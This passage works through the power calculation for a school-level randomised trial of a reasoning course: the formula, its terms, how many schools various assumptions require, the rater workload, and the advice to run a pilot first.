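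J = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n] ÷ δ²

- **δ** is the effect, in SD, that the trial should be able to detect. It enters as a square, so half the effect takes four times as many schools.
- **n** is the number of students tested per school, here 25.
- **ρ** is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. At 0.15, two students from the same school resemble each other somewhat more than two students from different schools.
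- **1.96** is how many standard errors from zero an estimate has to lie to count as statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.
- **0.84** gives the trial 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real.
- **4** arises because each group has only half of the schools, which doubles the variance of its average, and because subtracting one average from the other adds the two variances together.

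The term in brackets is the variance of one class's average score. With the numbers above, it is 0.15 + 0.85/25 = 0.184. More students per class would shrink only the 0.85/25 term. Multiplying 0.184 by 4 and by 2.8² gives about 5.77.

If the unit works as well as the Bihar course did at first, δ is 0.32 and the trial needs 57 schools (5.77 ÷ 0.32² ≈ 56.3), or 1,425 students. It would need only about 307 students if researchers could randomly assign them individually.

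Under the rule from Watts and colleagues, the effect a year later would be 0.21 SD. To detect it, the trial needs 131 schools (5.77 ÷ 0.0441, which is 0.21 squared). If 27% of students miss the second test, as in East Africa, about 18 remain in each class. The bracketed term in the formula then rises to 0.197, and the trial needs 140 schools.

Those figures depend on assumptions that may turn out wrong. The table shows how many schools the one-year test would need if one assumption at a time were different:

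| Assumption | Schools |
|---|---|
| As above, with no students lost | 131 |
| Two classes of 25 per school | 119 |
| Earlier scores explain half of the variation, both between and within schools | 66 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.05 | 63 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.25 | 200 |
| One school in five never teaches the unit | 205 |
| Initial effect of 0.24 SD, the average for character education | About 200 |

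Testing students before the course is the cheapest way to improve the study. No existing school test measures these skills, so researchers would have to use another pair of cases that students have not seen. Adding classes would barely reduce the number of schools needed, because the study would still need 107 schools even with an unlimited number of students in each.

Marking would also take time. With 140 schools, 3,500 students would each answer two cases at the end of the course and about 2,555 would do so a year later. If two raters each spent four minutes on every answer, marking would take about 1,600 hours. If the second rater read only a fifth of the answers, the total would fall to about 970 hours, and we could still see how often the raters disagree.

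Disagreement between raters also affects how large the trial needs to be. If the true improvement in students' reasoning is 0.32 SD, but 30% of the variation in scores comes from rater disagreement and other noise, the measured effect would be about 0.27 SD, and the test at the end of the course would need 81 schools instead of 57.

All taught schools should get the refreshers, because the trial would be too small to test them separately. If only half of the 70 taught schools got them, a comparison of the two halves could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.30 SD or more, which is larger than the whole forecast effect of 0.21 SD. With refreshers in every taught school, the one-year result would measure the combined effect of the course and the refreshers. The forecast assumes no refreshers, so it may be low.

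A team should first run a pilot in four or five schools to find out whether teachers can finish the lessons in an hour and whether raters agree. The pilot can't give a useful estimate of the effect. If the team could then recruit only 57 schools for a trial, it would have about a 45% chance of detecting the one-year effect, even if it lost no students. It would do better to work with teams in other regions than to run a trial in which a non-significant result would mean very little.
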